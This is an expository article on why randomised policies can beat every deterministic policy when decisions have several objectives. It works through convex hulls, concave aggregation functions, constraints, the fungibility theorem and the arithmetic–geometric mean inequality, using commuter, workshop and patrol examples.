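# Randomised policies as optimal solutions to decision problems with several objectives

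## What is a randomised policy, and why does a single objective rarely need one?

A randomised policy is a rule for making decisions that leaves at least one choice to a lottery with stated odds. The idea belongs to decision theory and the mathematics of planning, which study how someone should act when choices have uncertain results. If the decision-maker cares about only one quantity, such as profit or travel time, some fixed rule is normally as good as any lottery. But a lottery with the right odds can be better than every fixed rule when the decision-maker cares about several quantities that conflict. The proof of the first claim is short, and the second claim depends on where that proof stops working.

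Most real decision problems have several competing objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Storing more water for irrigation makes a flood more likely, so the operator has to compromise between them.

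### Fixed rules and lotteries

A smaller example from *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) is enough to explain most of the definitions. A commuter can take the train or ride a bicycle during a strike that is delaying many of the trains. The commuter wants to reach work on time as often as possible and to have a short journey on average.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the decision-maker can meet. "Take the train, but cycle if there is a strike" is a deterministic policy, because the commuter always makes the same choice in the same situation. "If there is a strike, toss a coin" is a randomised policy. A situation can include any detail the decision-maker can observe and remember, such as the weather, the day of the week, or how late yesterday's train was.

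The commuter might toss the coin afresh every strike morning, or toss it once, on Sunday evening, to pick one of two fixed rules ("always train" or "always bicycle") and follow that rule all week. The second kind of randomised policy, in which one deterministic policy is drawn at the start and followed throughout, is called a mixture.

Anyone who remembers what has happened so far can get the same odds by drawing lots along the way or once at the start. Suppose the week has two strike mornings. If the commuter tosses a fair coin on each, train–train, train–bicycle, bicycle–train and bicycle–bicycle each have a one-in-four chance, just as they would if the commuter drew one of those four plans on Sunday. The general result is Kuhn's theorem, which, as Main and Randour explain, implies that in the standard model of step-by-step decisions every policy that draws lots along the way has an equivalent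 that draws once at the start, and vice versa. The equivalent mixture can be unwieldy (a coin toss at every step of an endless process corresponds to a draw from uncountably many plans), but it exists, so an argument about mixtures also covers policies that draw lots along the way.

### From results to a single score

Suppose the commuter's train arrives on time on 80 per cent of days and takes 25 minutes on average, while the bicycle is on time every day and takes 35 minutes. Each policy then has a value vector, which lists its expected result for each objective: (80, 25) for the train and (100, 35) for the bicycle. The achievable set contains the value vectors of all allowed policies.

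A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If we compare only the two fixed rules, both are Pareto-optimal, because the bicycle is more punctual and the train is quicker. A bus that arrived on time on 75 per cent of days and took 40 minutes would not be Pareto-optimal, because the train is both quicker and more punctual.

Pareto-optimality rules out the bus but not the train or the bicycle. To choose between those two, the commuter needs an aggregation function, which turns the results on all objectives into one score. (Much of the literature calls it a scalarisation function or a utility function.) The simplest is a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine, where each policy yields an expected quantity of each of several minerals.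 The weights are the minerals' market prices, so the score is the expected market value of everything mined. Other aggregation functions multiply the results or use the lowest one as the score.

A weighted sum turns several objectives into one. If the commuter counts a percentage point of punctuality as worth a minute of travel, the train scores 80 − 25 = 55 and the bicycle scores 100 − 35 = 65. Each score is the expected value of a single quantity. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn by trial and error), has hypothesised that such a conversion is always possible in principle, since whatever people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. Roijers and colleagues reply that the conversion can break down when the objectives are combined by something other than a weighted sum. The scores of the separate steps may then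 no longer add up to the score of the whole, which the standard methods rely on them to do.

### Why one expected value gains nothing from a lottery

Take fixed policies with expected results $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and a mixture that follows policy $i$ with probability $p_i$. Write $V_{\max}$ for the largest of the $V_i$. Then

$$V_{\text{mixture}} = p_1V_1 + \dots + p_nV_n$$
$$\le p_1V_{\max} + \dots + p_nV_{\max} = V_{\max}.$$

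The first line is the definition of expected value. The second line replaces each result with the largest one and uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one. So the average cannot exceed the largest result. The commuter who tosses a fair coin between 55 and 65 expects 60, and would do better to cycle.

When there are infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Someone who will receive whatever sum below one pound they name, for example, could always name a slightly larger one. Choosing the answer by lottery doesn't help, because some fixed answer always pays at least as much as the lottery does on average. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an optimum that can't be attained from a real gain from randomising.

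*Why Be Random?* (2019), by the philosopher Thomas Icard, states the condition behind the proof more generally. It considers any method of valuing lotteries under which a lottery is never worth more than the weighted average of its possible outcomes. Mathematicians call such a valuation convex. Expected value is convex because it values a lottery at exactly that average. Under a convex valuation, no lottery can be strictly better than the best fixed option, so anyone who claims that one is must show where convexity fails.

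The inequality allows a randomised choice to be optimal only when the best options tie. Suppose the commuter values a percentage point of punctuality at half a minute instead of a whole one. The train now scores 40 − 25 = 15, the bicycle scores 50 − 35 = 15, and so does every lottery between them. The commuter may toss a coin but doesn't need to. Icard points out that, according to decision theory, any way of breaking the symmetry is acceptable. Choosing at random would save Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally good piles of hay, but so would a habit of turning left. A small change in the commuter's valuation also breaks the tie. At 0.51 minutes per point the bicycle scores higher, and any chance of taking the train lowers the expected score.

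### When one choice leads to another

The commuter's days are separate, but often a choice today changes the situations that the decision-maker will meet tomorrow. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, chance transitions and rewards. For example, a company might decide every morning what to do with a bus whose engine is sound, worn or broken. The engine's condition is the state, and the actions are running the bus, servicing it and replacing the engine. Each action brings in or costs some money, which is the reward. The odds for the engine's condition the next morning depend only on the present state and action. The company usually discounts future rewards, so a reward $k$ steps in the future counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

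A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a single discounted reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is a textbook theorem, and recent work such as *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) still starts from it. The company therefore loses nothing by always taking the same action for a given condition of the engine.

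The reason is the same averaging argument, applied at every state. The best total that the company can expect from state $s$, written $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The bracket gives one number for each action. A lottery over actions gives an average of those numbers, as Feinstein and colleagues observe, so the action with the largest number does at least as well. Nor does the company need to look back at its records. Money already earned is a fixed amount that no later choice can alter, and the odds of what comes next depend only on where the engine is now. Main and Randour note that other familiar criteria with a single number, such as the average reward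 over the long run, also have optimal policies that need neither memory nor chance.

### The exceptions

A single objective can require a randomised policy in two kinds of problem. In the first, an opponent anticipates the choice. For example, a penalty kicker gains from being unpredictable to a goalkeeper because the value of each corner depends on how the kicker chooses. The proof above does not apply here because it takes the value of each option as fixed.

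The other is a decision-maker who cannot tell two situations apart, like the absent-minded driver that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) made famous in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In Icard's example, a driver will pass 35 identical stop signs on empty roads. At each one there is a 10 per cent chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20, so driving through costs 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car at a compounding rate, with $K$ stops costing $1.1^K$ in total. A driver who keeps count should stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, for an expected cost of about 27.1.

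Without memory, the driver can't tell the signs apart, so only two fixed rules remain. Always stopping costs about 28.1 and never stopping costs 70. Going through each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, which is lower than either.

The lottery here doesn't contradict the proof, because it is not a mixture of the two fixed rules that are left. A mixture would mean one toss at the start between "always stop" and "never stop", which would give some weighted average of 28.1 and 70. A fresh lottery at each sign lets the driver go through about three signs out of 35, which no fixed rule without memory can do. Kuhn's theorem, which made the two sorts of lottery interchangeable, doesn't hold for a driver who forgets.

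According to *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015), a decision-maker without memory who wants to maximise discounted reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic at every observation that identifies the true state. Such a decision-maker therefore needs to randomise, if at all, only at observations that more than one state could produce.

People also randomise in other single-objective settings, such as in clinical trials or when a learner tries unfamiliar options to see what they yield. Icard grants that this is often sensible. A person who could put probabilities on everything relevant would have some fixed plan at least as good as randomising, but working out that plan may take more thought than anyone can manage, and a lottery may look like the best option when the time comes to act. That is a reason to randomise when the best fixed plan is unknown, but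 it doesn't make the lottery better than that plan.

### Three options and two targets

With several objectives, a randomised policy can be needed even when there is no opponent and the decision-maker forgets nothing. The smallest useful example has two objectives and three options. Option A scores (1, 0), which means full marks on the first objective and none on the second. Option B scores (0, 1). Option C is a compromise that scores $(c, c)$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

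Roijers and colleagues give a concrete version in which a mining company can send its equipment to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may well prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients who want different things. The same survey adapts a 1982 example from White with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Dividing these by three gives A, B and C with $c = 1/3$. Rodriguez-Soto uses only A and B, and Feinstein and colleagues use a matching pair in which the numbers are costs.

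A does best on the first target, followed by C and then B, and the order is reversed on the second target. Switching from any option to another therefore improves the result on one target and worsens it on the other. If the decision-maker can choose only among these three, all of them are Pareto-optimal for every $c$ strictly between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker can also draw lots between A and B, whether C is still worth choosing depends on $c$ and on the aggregation function.

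## Why can a lottery over policies beat every fixed policy when there are several objectives?

Suppose policy A scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, policy B scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and policy C scores 1/3 on both. A decision-maker who picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise gets an expected score of $p$ on the first objective and $1-p$ on the second. An even lottery therefore gives an expected score of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than C. A and B each beat this lottery on one objective but score 0 on the other, so the lottery is the best choice for a decision-maker who wants a decent expected score on both.

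### From separate points to a filled shape

On a graph with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, A, B and C are three separate points. A mixture's value vector is still a weighted average, now taken separately for each objective. Every lottery between A and B therefore lies on the line segment joining them, halfway along if the odds are even and closer to A if A is more likely. Lotteries over all three fill in the triangle with corners A, B and C. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, and its outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

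On the line from A to B, the two results add up to 1. C's results add up to $2c$, so C lies below the line when $c < 0.5$ and above it when $c > 0.5$.

If $c$ is below 0.5, C lies below the line, and the even lottery beats it on both objectives. C is then Pareto-optimal among the three fixed options, but not once lotteries are available. In White's version, the even lottery has expected results of (1.5, 1.5), compared with (1, 1) for C. If $c$ is exactly 0.5, C and the even lottery have the same expected results.

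If $c$ is above 0.5, C beats the even lottery between A and B, but other lotteries remain useful. Suppose $c$ is 0.6 and the decision-maker needs at least 0.3 on the second objective and wants as much as possible on the first. C alone gives 0.6 on the first objective. A lottery between A and B that just meets the requirement gives 0.7, and an even lottery between A and C gives 0.8 while also meeting the requirement exactly. Roijers and colleagues therefore advise mixing only policies that are neighbours on the outer edge of the hull, since a line between two distant corners can lie below a third.

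The proof that a lottery gains nothing with a single objective still holds for each objective separately. No lottery has an expected value above 1 on the first objective, for example, because A gives 1 and no policy gives more. But the proof doesn't cover the two together, because it replaces every result with the largest one, and none of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3) is at least as large as the others on both objectives.

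The even lottery can also be the only way to get a Pareto-optimal result. Feinstein and colleagues describe a process in which the first action determines which of two costs the decision-maker incurs from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, one action leads to costs of (9, 0) and the other to (0, 9). Every deterministic policy has one of these two expected costs. Tossing a fair coin at the start gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5), and no other policy lowers one of these without raising the other.

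### Hulls for long chains of decisions

The same geometry applies to Markov decision processes, even those with a great many deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study processes with finitely many states and actions in which each objective is a long-run average. They prove, under a standard assumption about how the states connect, that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Deterministic policies produce the corners. To reach a point on an edge between two Pareto-optimal corners, the decision-maker needs to randomise in only one state.

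The right odds in that state can differ from the odds for choosing between whole policies. Suppose the bus company has two policies that differ only in whether it services a worn engine or keeps the bus running. Under the servicing policy the engine is worn on 20 per cent of days, and under the running policy on 60 per cent. To get results halfway between the two, the company could toss a fair coin once and follow one policy for good. If it instead draws lots each time it finds the engine worn, it should service the engine one time in four, because halfway between the two policies the engine is worn on 40 per cent of days and serviced on 10 per cent.

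Main and Randour show that very little of this depends on the kind of objective. If every policy has a finite expected result on each objective, then any policy's expected result is a weighted average of the expected results of deterministic policies, so a lottery over those policies can achieve it. This holds even if the achievable set has a curved outline instead of flat faces.

### Which goals select a lottery?

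The hull contains the available results. Whether the best one lies at a corner or between corners depends on the goal.

Maximising a weighted sum never requires a lottery. The weighted sum of a lottery's expected results is the average of its options' weighted sums, so the single-objective proof applies. On the graph, points with the same weighted sum form a straight line. As that line moves outwards, the last part of the hull it touches always includes a corner. Roijers and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that deterministic policies suffice for a weighted sum in any multi-objective Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as "by far the most popular" way of combining objectives in such problems, so a planner who follows common practice need not randomise.

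A lottery can beat every fixed policy when the aggregation function is curved and concave. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never less than the average of its values at those points. One example is the sum of the square roots, $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the expected results. A and B each score 1, and C from the opening example scores about 1.15, but the even lottery between A and B scores $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.41. Compared with always choosing A, the lottery lowers the first square root by about 0.29 and raises the second by about 0.71.

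The best odds need not be even. If the first objective counts double, so that the score is $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the best lottery picks A with probability 4/5 and scores about 2.24, against 2 for always choosing A. A lottery can also be optimal when the score is the product of the results.

Concavity makes a gain from randomising possible but does not guarantee one. The sum of the square roots is concave, but the fixed option C maximises it whenever $c$ is above 0.5. The function $x^2 + y^2$ is higher at the corners, so A scores 1 and the even lottery scores only 0.5. Because this function is convex, Icard's condition rules out a gain from randomising.

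All these scores are calculated from expected results. Any single draw between A and B still leaves one objective with nothing, so a decision-maker who minds that has a different problem to solve.

Some goals set a minimum or maximum for one objective instead of using a score, as in the example that requires at least 0.3 on the second. An exact target can require randomising. If $c$ is 1/3, the only way to expect exactly (0.7, 0.3) is to pick A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. But a strict ranking, in which the second objective only breaks ties on the first, never requires a lottery. Main and Randour prove that, when expected results are finite, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any given randomised one under such a ranking.

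### A cap on average harm

A workshop can do each job by a fast method, which yields 10 units of output and causes 1 unit of harm, or by a slow method, which yields 4 units of output and causes no harm. The goal is to maximise output while keeping average harm per job at or below 0.25.

If the workshop has to use the same method for every job, it must use the slow one and accept an output of 4. Suppose instead that it uses the fast method with probability $p$. Then

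$$\text{expected output} = 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p,$$
$$\text{expected harm} = p.$$

Output rises with $p$, so the workshop should set $p$ to 0.25, the highest value the cap allows. It then uses the fast method for a quarter of its jobs and the slow one for the rest, and its expected output is 5.5.

The gain of 1.5 comes from using the harm allowance that the slow method leaves unused. The workshop would always use the slow method if the cap were 0 and the fast method if it were 1, so it needs a lottery only for caps in between. A third method that caused exactly 0.25 units of harm on every job would be better than the lottery if it yielded more than 5.5, just as C is better than the even lottery if $c$ is more than 0.5. But the cap applies only to average harm, so each job done by the fast method still causes a full unit.

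### The commuter's two requirements

The commuter in *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals* (Main and Randour, 2024) wants a more than 90 per cent chance of being on time, which means arriving within 40 minutes, and an expected journey of less than 27 minutes. The figures used earlier for the train and the bicycle were simplified. In the paper, the bicycle takes 30 minutes. An attempt to catch the train has a one-in-four chance of success, and if it succeeds, the commuter arrives 10 minutes later. If it fails, the commuter loses 5 minutes and is back at home, free to try again or to cycle.

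A deterministic policy here either sets the number of attempts to make before cycling or never cycles. This table gives the results.

| Policy | Chance of being on time | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 100% | 30.0 |
| Try the train once, then cycle | 100% | 28.8 |
| Try twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 |
| Try three times, then cycle | 57.8% | 27.1 |
| Try four times, then cycle | 68.4% | 26.6 |
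| Keep trying the train | 86.7% | 25.0 |

After three failed attempts it is too late to cycle to work on time, so the chance of being on time drops from 100 to 57.8 per cent. It climbs again with more than four attempts, but never exceeds 86.7 per cent, the chance for a commuter who keeps trying the train. No deterministic policy is therefore both punctual enough and quick enough.

The commuter can meet both requirements by tossing a fair coin before setting out. If it lands heads, the commuter keeps trying the train, and if it lands tails, the commuter tries the train twice and then cycles. The chance of being on time is about 93.3 per cent, the average of 86.7 and 100 per cent, and the expected journey is about 26.4 minutes.

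The coin doesn't have to be fair, because any probability of "keep trying" between about 0.29 and 0.75 meets both requirements. If the commuter wants to be on time with a probability above 95 per cent, a threshold that Main and Randour mark on their graph, the upper limit falls to about 0.37. A fair coin then no longer meets both requirements, but a one-in-three chance of "keep trying" still does.

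Mixing these two policies makes neither of them quicker or more punctual. Main and Randour conclude that in many problems randomisation is useful only for balancing results across objectives.

### The equal-weight tie

It is tempting to think that well-chosen weights could do the work of the lottery. For A and B, equal weights look like the natural way to express equal concern for the two objectives. But a policy that picks A with probability $p$ then scores

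$$\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. The even lottery is among the best policies, but so are "always A", "always B" and a lottery with odds of 99 to 1. Someone who maximises the sum may choose the even lottery but has no reason to. As with the commuter's tie between train and bicycle, any change in the weights leaves one fixed option as the only best policy. No weights make the even lottery the only best one.

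The workshop has the same difficulty. Suppose it drops the cap and instead subtracts $\lambda$ units of output for each unit of harm. The fast method scores $10 - \lambda$ and the slow one scores 4. If $\lambda$ is below 6, the workshop always uses the fast method and causes four times the harm that the cap allowed. If $\lambda$ is above 6, it always uses the slow method and gives up the extra output. If $\lambda$ is exactly 6, every lottery scores the same.

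A charge of 6 can still be used to find the workshop's best output under the cap. If the charge applies only to harm above the cap, and harm below it is credited at the same rate, the workshop's score is output minus $6 \times (\text{harm} - 0.25)$. This score is 5.5 for the fast method, the slow method and every lottery between them, and 5.5 is also the best output available under the cap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) concerns the general form of this result, in which some set of weights gives the same best value as the original constrained problem. The weights give this value without identifying a policy that achieves it. According to the same paper, even finding good weights can be as hard as solving the whole problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the result that the final policy achieves.

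Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the tie in a sequential problem. A patrolling machine moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, so that the machine spends a third of its time in each place.

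Weights can replace the requirements, with each step at the base worth 1. If each region is worth less than 1 per step, the machine does best to spend half its time at the base, so it can't give both regions their third. If one region is worth more than 1, and more than the other region, the best policy is to go there and stay. If both regions are worth exactly 1, every policy has the same score, because the machine gets 1 per step wherever it is. The right policy is then among the best ones, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this a "tautology" because it doesn't help to find that policy.

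They also explain why such ties should be common. A problem with constraints often has a randomised optimum, and any optimum of such a problem must also maximise the weighted sum at the right weights. Because the weighted sum is a single score, it always has a deterministic optimum too. The two policies therefore tie, and the weights alone can't pick out the randomised one.

Their remedy is to keep changing the weights while the machine runs. A region's weight goes up when it has had less than its share of the machine's time, and comes down when it has had more. In their simulation, the machine switched back and forth between always leaving the first region and always staying there. Neither rule meets the requirements on its own, but over the whole run the machine spent a third of its time in the first region, as required.

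### The fungibility theorem

A well-known theorem holds that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, with non-negative weights. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that credits the result to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, uses it to argue that people torn between values should choose weights and maximise the sum. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which they should exchange one value for another. (Harsanyi's theorem reaches a similar conclusion from different premises.) If the theorem is right and maximising a weighted sum never requires a lottery, lotteries may seem unnecessary.

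*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a formal statement and a short proof for two parties who share a machine. The proof assumes that the machine can choose randomly between policies, which makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex.

On the graph, the points that are better than a Pareto-optimal policy on both objectives lie above and to the right of its value vector. None of them is achievable, or the policy would not be Pareto-optimal. The achievable points and the better points therefore form two convex regions that don't overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such regions. The slope of that line gives the weights, which can't be negative because the better region extends without limit upwards and to the right. No achievable point lies beyond the line, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal one. For the even lottery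 between A and B, the line passes through A and B, and the weights are equal.

The first step of the proof relies on lotteries, and the theorem is false without them. Let $c$ be 0.4 and allow only the three fixed options. C is Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. With weights that add up to 1, C always scores 0.4, while whichever of A and B has the larger weight scores at least 0.5. For this reason, *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) equates the Pareto-optimal policies with those that maximise some weighted sum only when the set of policies includes randomised ones. Since the theorem depends on lotteries, it would be odd to use it to argue that they are dispensable.

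The theorem also guarantees only that the chosen policy maximises some weighted sum, not that maximising that sum will lead back to the same policy. The even lottery maximises the sum with equal weights, but so does "always A". Someone who chose the lottery, worked out the weights and gave them to a planning program could therefore get back a policy that ignores the second objective entirely. That policy would still be Pareto-optimal, as any policy that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights must be.

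The weights also depend on the options. Suppose the decision-maker maximises $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ and B improves from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The best lottery now picks A with probability 1/3 and has an expected outcome of about (0.33, 1.33). The weights for the line through A and B change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, although the decision-maker's goal hasn't changed. A decision-maker who kept the equal weights would always choose B and get nothing on the first objective.

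A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* made this objection in general terms, arguing that a procedure that always picks a Pareto-optimal result may need different weights for different sets of options, so no single weighted sum can reproduce it. The essay's author replied that a person could assign probabilities to the sets of options they might face, and then choose one set of weights for the whole procedure. The commenter answered that different probabilities would lead to different weights, which leaves the original difficulty in place. The commenter also said that using the weights in a bargaining problem would mean finding the agreed solution, deriving weights from it, and then having a machine use those weights to find the same solution again. For A and B, the machine might not find that solution, because of the tie.

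Weighted sums are still useful for finding the policies to mix. Roijers and colleagues show that if lotteries are allowed, a planner needs only a set of deterministic policies that includes a best one for every possible choice of weights, and can match every Pareto-optimal result by mixing them. Hayes and colleagues add that a finite number of such policies is enough when there are finitely many states and actions. The planner can find A and B with weighted sums and discard any C that lies below the line between them, but must choose the odds of the lottery based on the goal, whether that is a cap, a target or a concave aggregation function.

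## How does the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means lead to equal odds?

Suppose a decision-maker has $n$ targets, and each choice hits exactly one. The policy picks target $i$ with probability $p_i$. If a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, the expected result on target $i$ is $p_i$. Let the aggregation function be the product of the expected results, $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$, which is zero if any $p_i$ is zero.

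With two or more targets, every deterministic policy scores zero, because it always hits the same target and never hits the others. Any lottery that gives each target some chance scores more than zero. If there are two targets and the lottery picks the first with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p-\tfrac12)^2$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

With more targets, the answer comes from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean of $n$ numbers is their sum divided by $n$, and the geometric mean is the $n$th root of their product. For non-negative numbers the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. Probabilities add up to 1, so their arithmetic mean is $1/n$ whatever the odds. Therefore

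$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n} \le \frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n}{n} = \frac1n.$$

The product of the $n$ odds can't exceed $1/n^n$, and only equal odds reach that value. With three targets, equal odds give a product of 1/27, or about 0.037. Odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.030, and odds of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.008.

The product can't distinguish between policies that leave a target out, because they all score zero. With three targets, "always target 1" ties with a coin toss between targets 1 and 2, even though the coin toss can hit one more target. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, faces the same problem with gambles that might end in extinction, and breaks such ties by replacing each zero with a tiny number $\varepsilon$ and letting it shrink. The coin toss then scores $\varepsilon/4$ and "always target 1" scores $\varepsilon^2$, so the coin toss ranks higher once $\varepsilon$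 is small enough. If no option can hit a particular target, every policy scores zero, and the decision-maker has to drop that target before using the product.

Equal odds depend on three assumptions: each choice serves only one target, the targets have equal weight, and the score is the product of the expected results. The averaging has to come before the multiplication, because each run hits only one target and so the product of its results is zero. Averaging those products over runs would give every policy a score of zero, and equal odds would have no advantage.

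### Unequal weights

Some targets may matter more than others. If each target $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the weighted product $p_1^{w_1}p_2^{w_2}\cdots p_n^{w_n}$, then the best odds are $p_i = w_i$.

The proof uses a weighted version of the inequality. For non-negative numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$x_1^{w_1}x_2^{w_2}\cdots x_n^{w_n} \le w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n,$$

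with equality only when all the $x_i$ are equal. The plain inequality is the case in which every weight is $1/n$, so one proof covers both. Eberl (2022), in *Pólya’s Proof of the Weighted Arithmetic–Geometric Mean Inequality*, gives a version that a computer can check line by line. It starts from the fact that $1+x \le e^x$ for every number $x$, with equality only at $x=0$.

Write $M$ for the weighted sum on the right-hand side. If $M$ is zero, every $x_i$ is zero and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, putting $x_i/M - 1$ in place of $x$ gives $x_i/M \le e^{x_i/M-1}$. Raising each of these inequalities to the power $w_i$ and multiplying them together gives

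$$\prod_i \left(\frac{x_i}{M}\right)^{w_i} \le \exp\left(\sum_i \frac{w_ix_i}{M} - \sum_i w_i\right) = e^{1-1} = 1.$$

Because the weights add up to 1, the left-hand side is the weighted product of the $x_i$ divided by $M$. The weighted product is therefore at most $M$. The two are equal only if every $x_i/M$ is 1.

To apply this to policies, set $x_i = p_i/w_i$. The weighted sum becomes $\sum_i w_i(p_i/w_i) = \sum_i p_i = 1$, so

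$$\prod_i p_i^{w_i} \le \prod_i w_i^{w_i},$$

with equality only when all the ratios $p_i/w_i$ are the same. Since the probabilities and the weights both add up to 1, that common ratio must be 1. Art of Problem Solving's *SFMT*, a page on a site for mathematics students, uses the same substitution for numbers with any fixed total.

With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, the best lottery has odds equal to the weights and scores about 0.364, while equal odds would score 0.333. A target with three times the weight of another has three times the chance of being chosen, and even the target with the smallest weight has some chance.

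Someone choosing between rival hypotheses can arrive at the same odds. Suppose a learner is 70 per cent sure of one hypothesis and 30 per cent sure of another, and a different action is best under each. Following each hypothesis is a target weighted by that hypothesis's probability. The weighted product is largest when the learner follows the first hypothesis 70 per cent of the time, whereas the weighted sum is largest when the learner always follows it. Matching the odds to the probabilities is called Thompson sampling. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups it with Nash bargaining and Kelly betting as techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average. A drawback of treating the hypotheses as exclusive targets is that Thompson sampling never takes an action that is second best under every hypothesis, however close to the best it is, because such an action hits no target.

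### Larger payoffs and higher starting points

So far a hit has counted as 1 on every target. Suppose instead that a hit on target $i$ pays $a_i$, so the expected result is $a_ip_i$. The score becomes

$$\prod_i (a_ip_i)^{w_i} = \prod_i a_i^{w_i} \times \prod_i p_i^{w_i}.$$

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on the odds, so the best odds are still $p_i=w_i$. If a hit on the first of two equally weighted targets scores 100 and a hit on the second scores 1, the best lottery is still a fair coin toss, with expected results of 50 and 0.5. The decision-maker doesn't need to know how a point on one objective compares with a point on another, because changing an objective's unit only multiplies its results by a constant.

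Adding a constant to an objective, however, can change the best odds, even though the effect of each choice stays the same. Suppose hitting either target adds 1 to its objective, but the first objective also receives an extra 0.5 whatever the decision-maker does. The expected results are $0.5+p$ and $1-p$, and their product is largest at $p=0.25$, which gives 0.75 on each. If the extra amount is 1, the product is $(1+p)(1-p)=1-p^2$, and the best policy is to choose the second target every time, without randomising.

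Harwood describes a starker case, in which the geometric average is taken over a gamble's possible outcomes instead of over objectives. A ship's captain must choose between 540,000 certain survivors and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a million survivors and a 90 per cent chance of 500,000. The gamble's geometric average is about 536,000, which is less than 540,000, so the captain should refuse it. If a distant fleet of a million people is still alive and the captain counts them too, the gamble's geometric average is about 1,544,000, compared with 1,540,000 for the safe option, so the captain should accept the gamble.

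Anyone who uses a product therefore has to decide what counts as zero. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) takes a common approach, subtracting a baseline $d_i$ from each result before multiplying. Someone still has to choose the baseline, but if it rises by the same constant as the results, the odds stay the same.

### Options that serve several targets

Most options affect more than one objective, so the expected results no longer equal the odds. Let option $k$ yield $v_i(k)$ on objective $i$, and let $V_i$ be the lottery's expected result on that objective. The best lottery must then pass a test that compares it with one option at a time.

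Suppose every $V_i$ is positive. Ranking lotteries by the weighted product is the same as ranking them by its logarithm, $\sum_i w_i\log V_i$. Now let the decision-maker follow option $k$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the existing lottery otherwise. Each $V_i$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)V_i+\varepsilon v_i(k)$, and the logarithm of the score starts to change at the rate

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{v_i(k)-V_i}{V_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{v_i(k)}{V_i} - 1.$$

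If this is positive, a little more of option $k$ would raise the score. At an optimum, then, every option must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{v_i(k)}{V_i} \le 1.$$

The sum must be exactly 1 for every option that the lottery chooses with positive probability. Under the lottery's probabilities, the average of $v_i(k)$ is $V_i$, so the average of the sums is $\sum_i w_iV_i/V_i = 1$. Since no sum exceeds 1, the average would be less than 1 if any option with positive probability had a sum below 1.

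Passing the test is also enough for a lottery to be optimal, and the proof uses the weighted inequality again. Take any other policy, with expected results $U_i$. Those results are averages of the options' results, so $\sum_i w_iU_i/V_i$ is at most 1 as well. Hence

$$\prod_i\left(\frac{U_i}{V_i}\right)^{w_i} \le \sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i}{V_i} \le 1,$$

so the other policy can't score higher. It can tie only if every $U_i$ equals $V_i$. Different lotteries may both be optimal, but they always have the same value vector.

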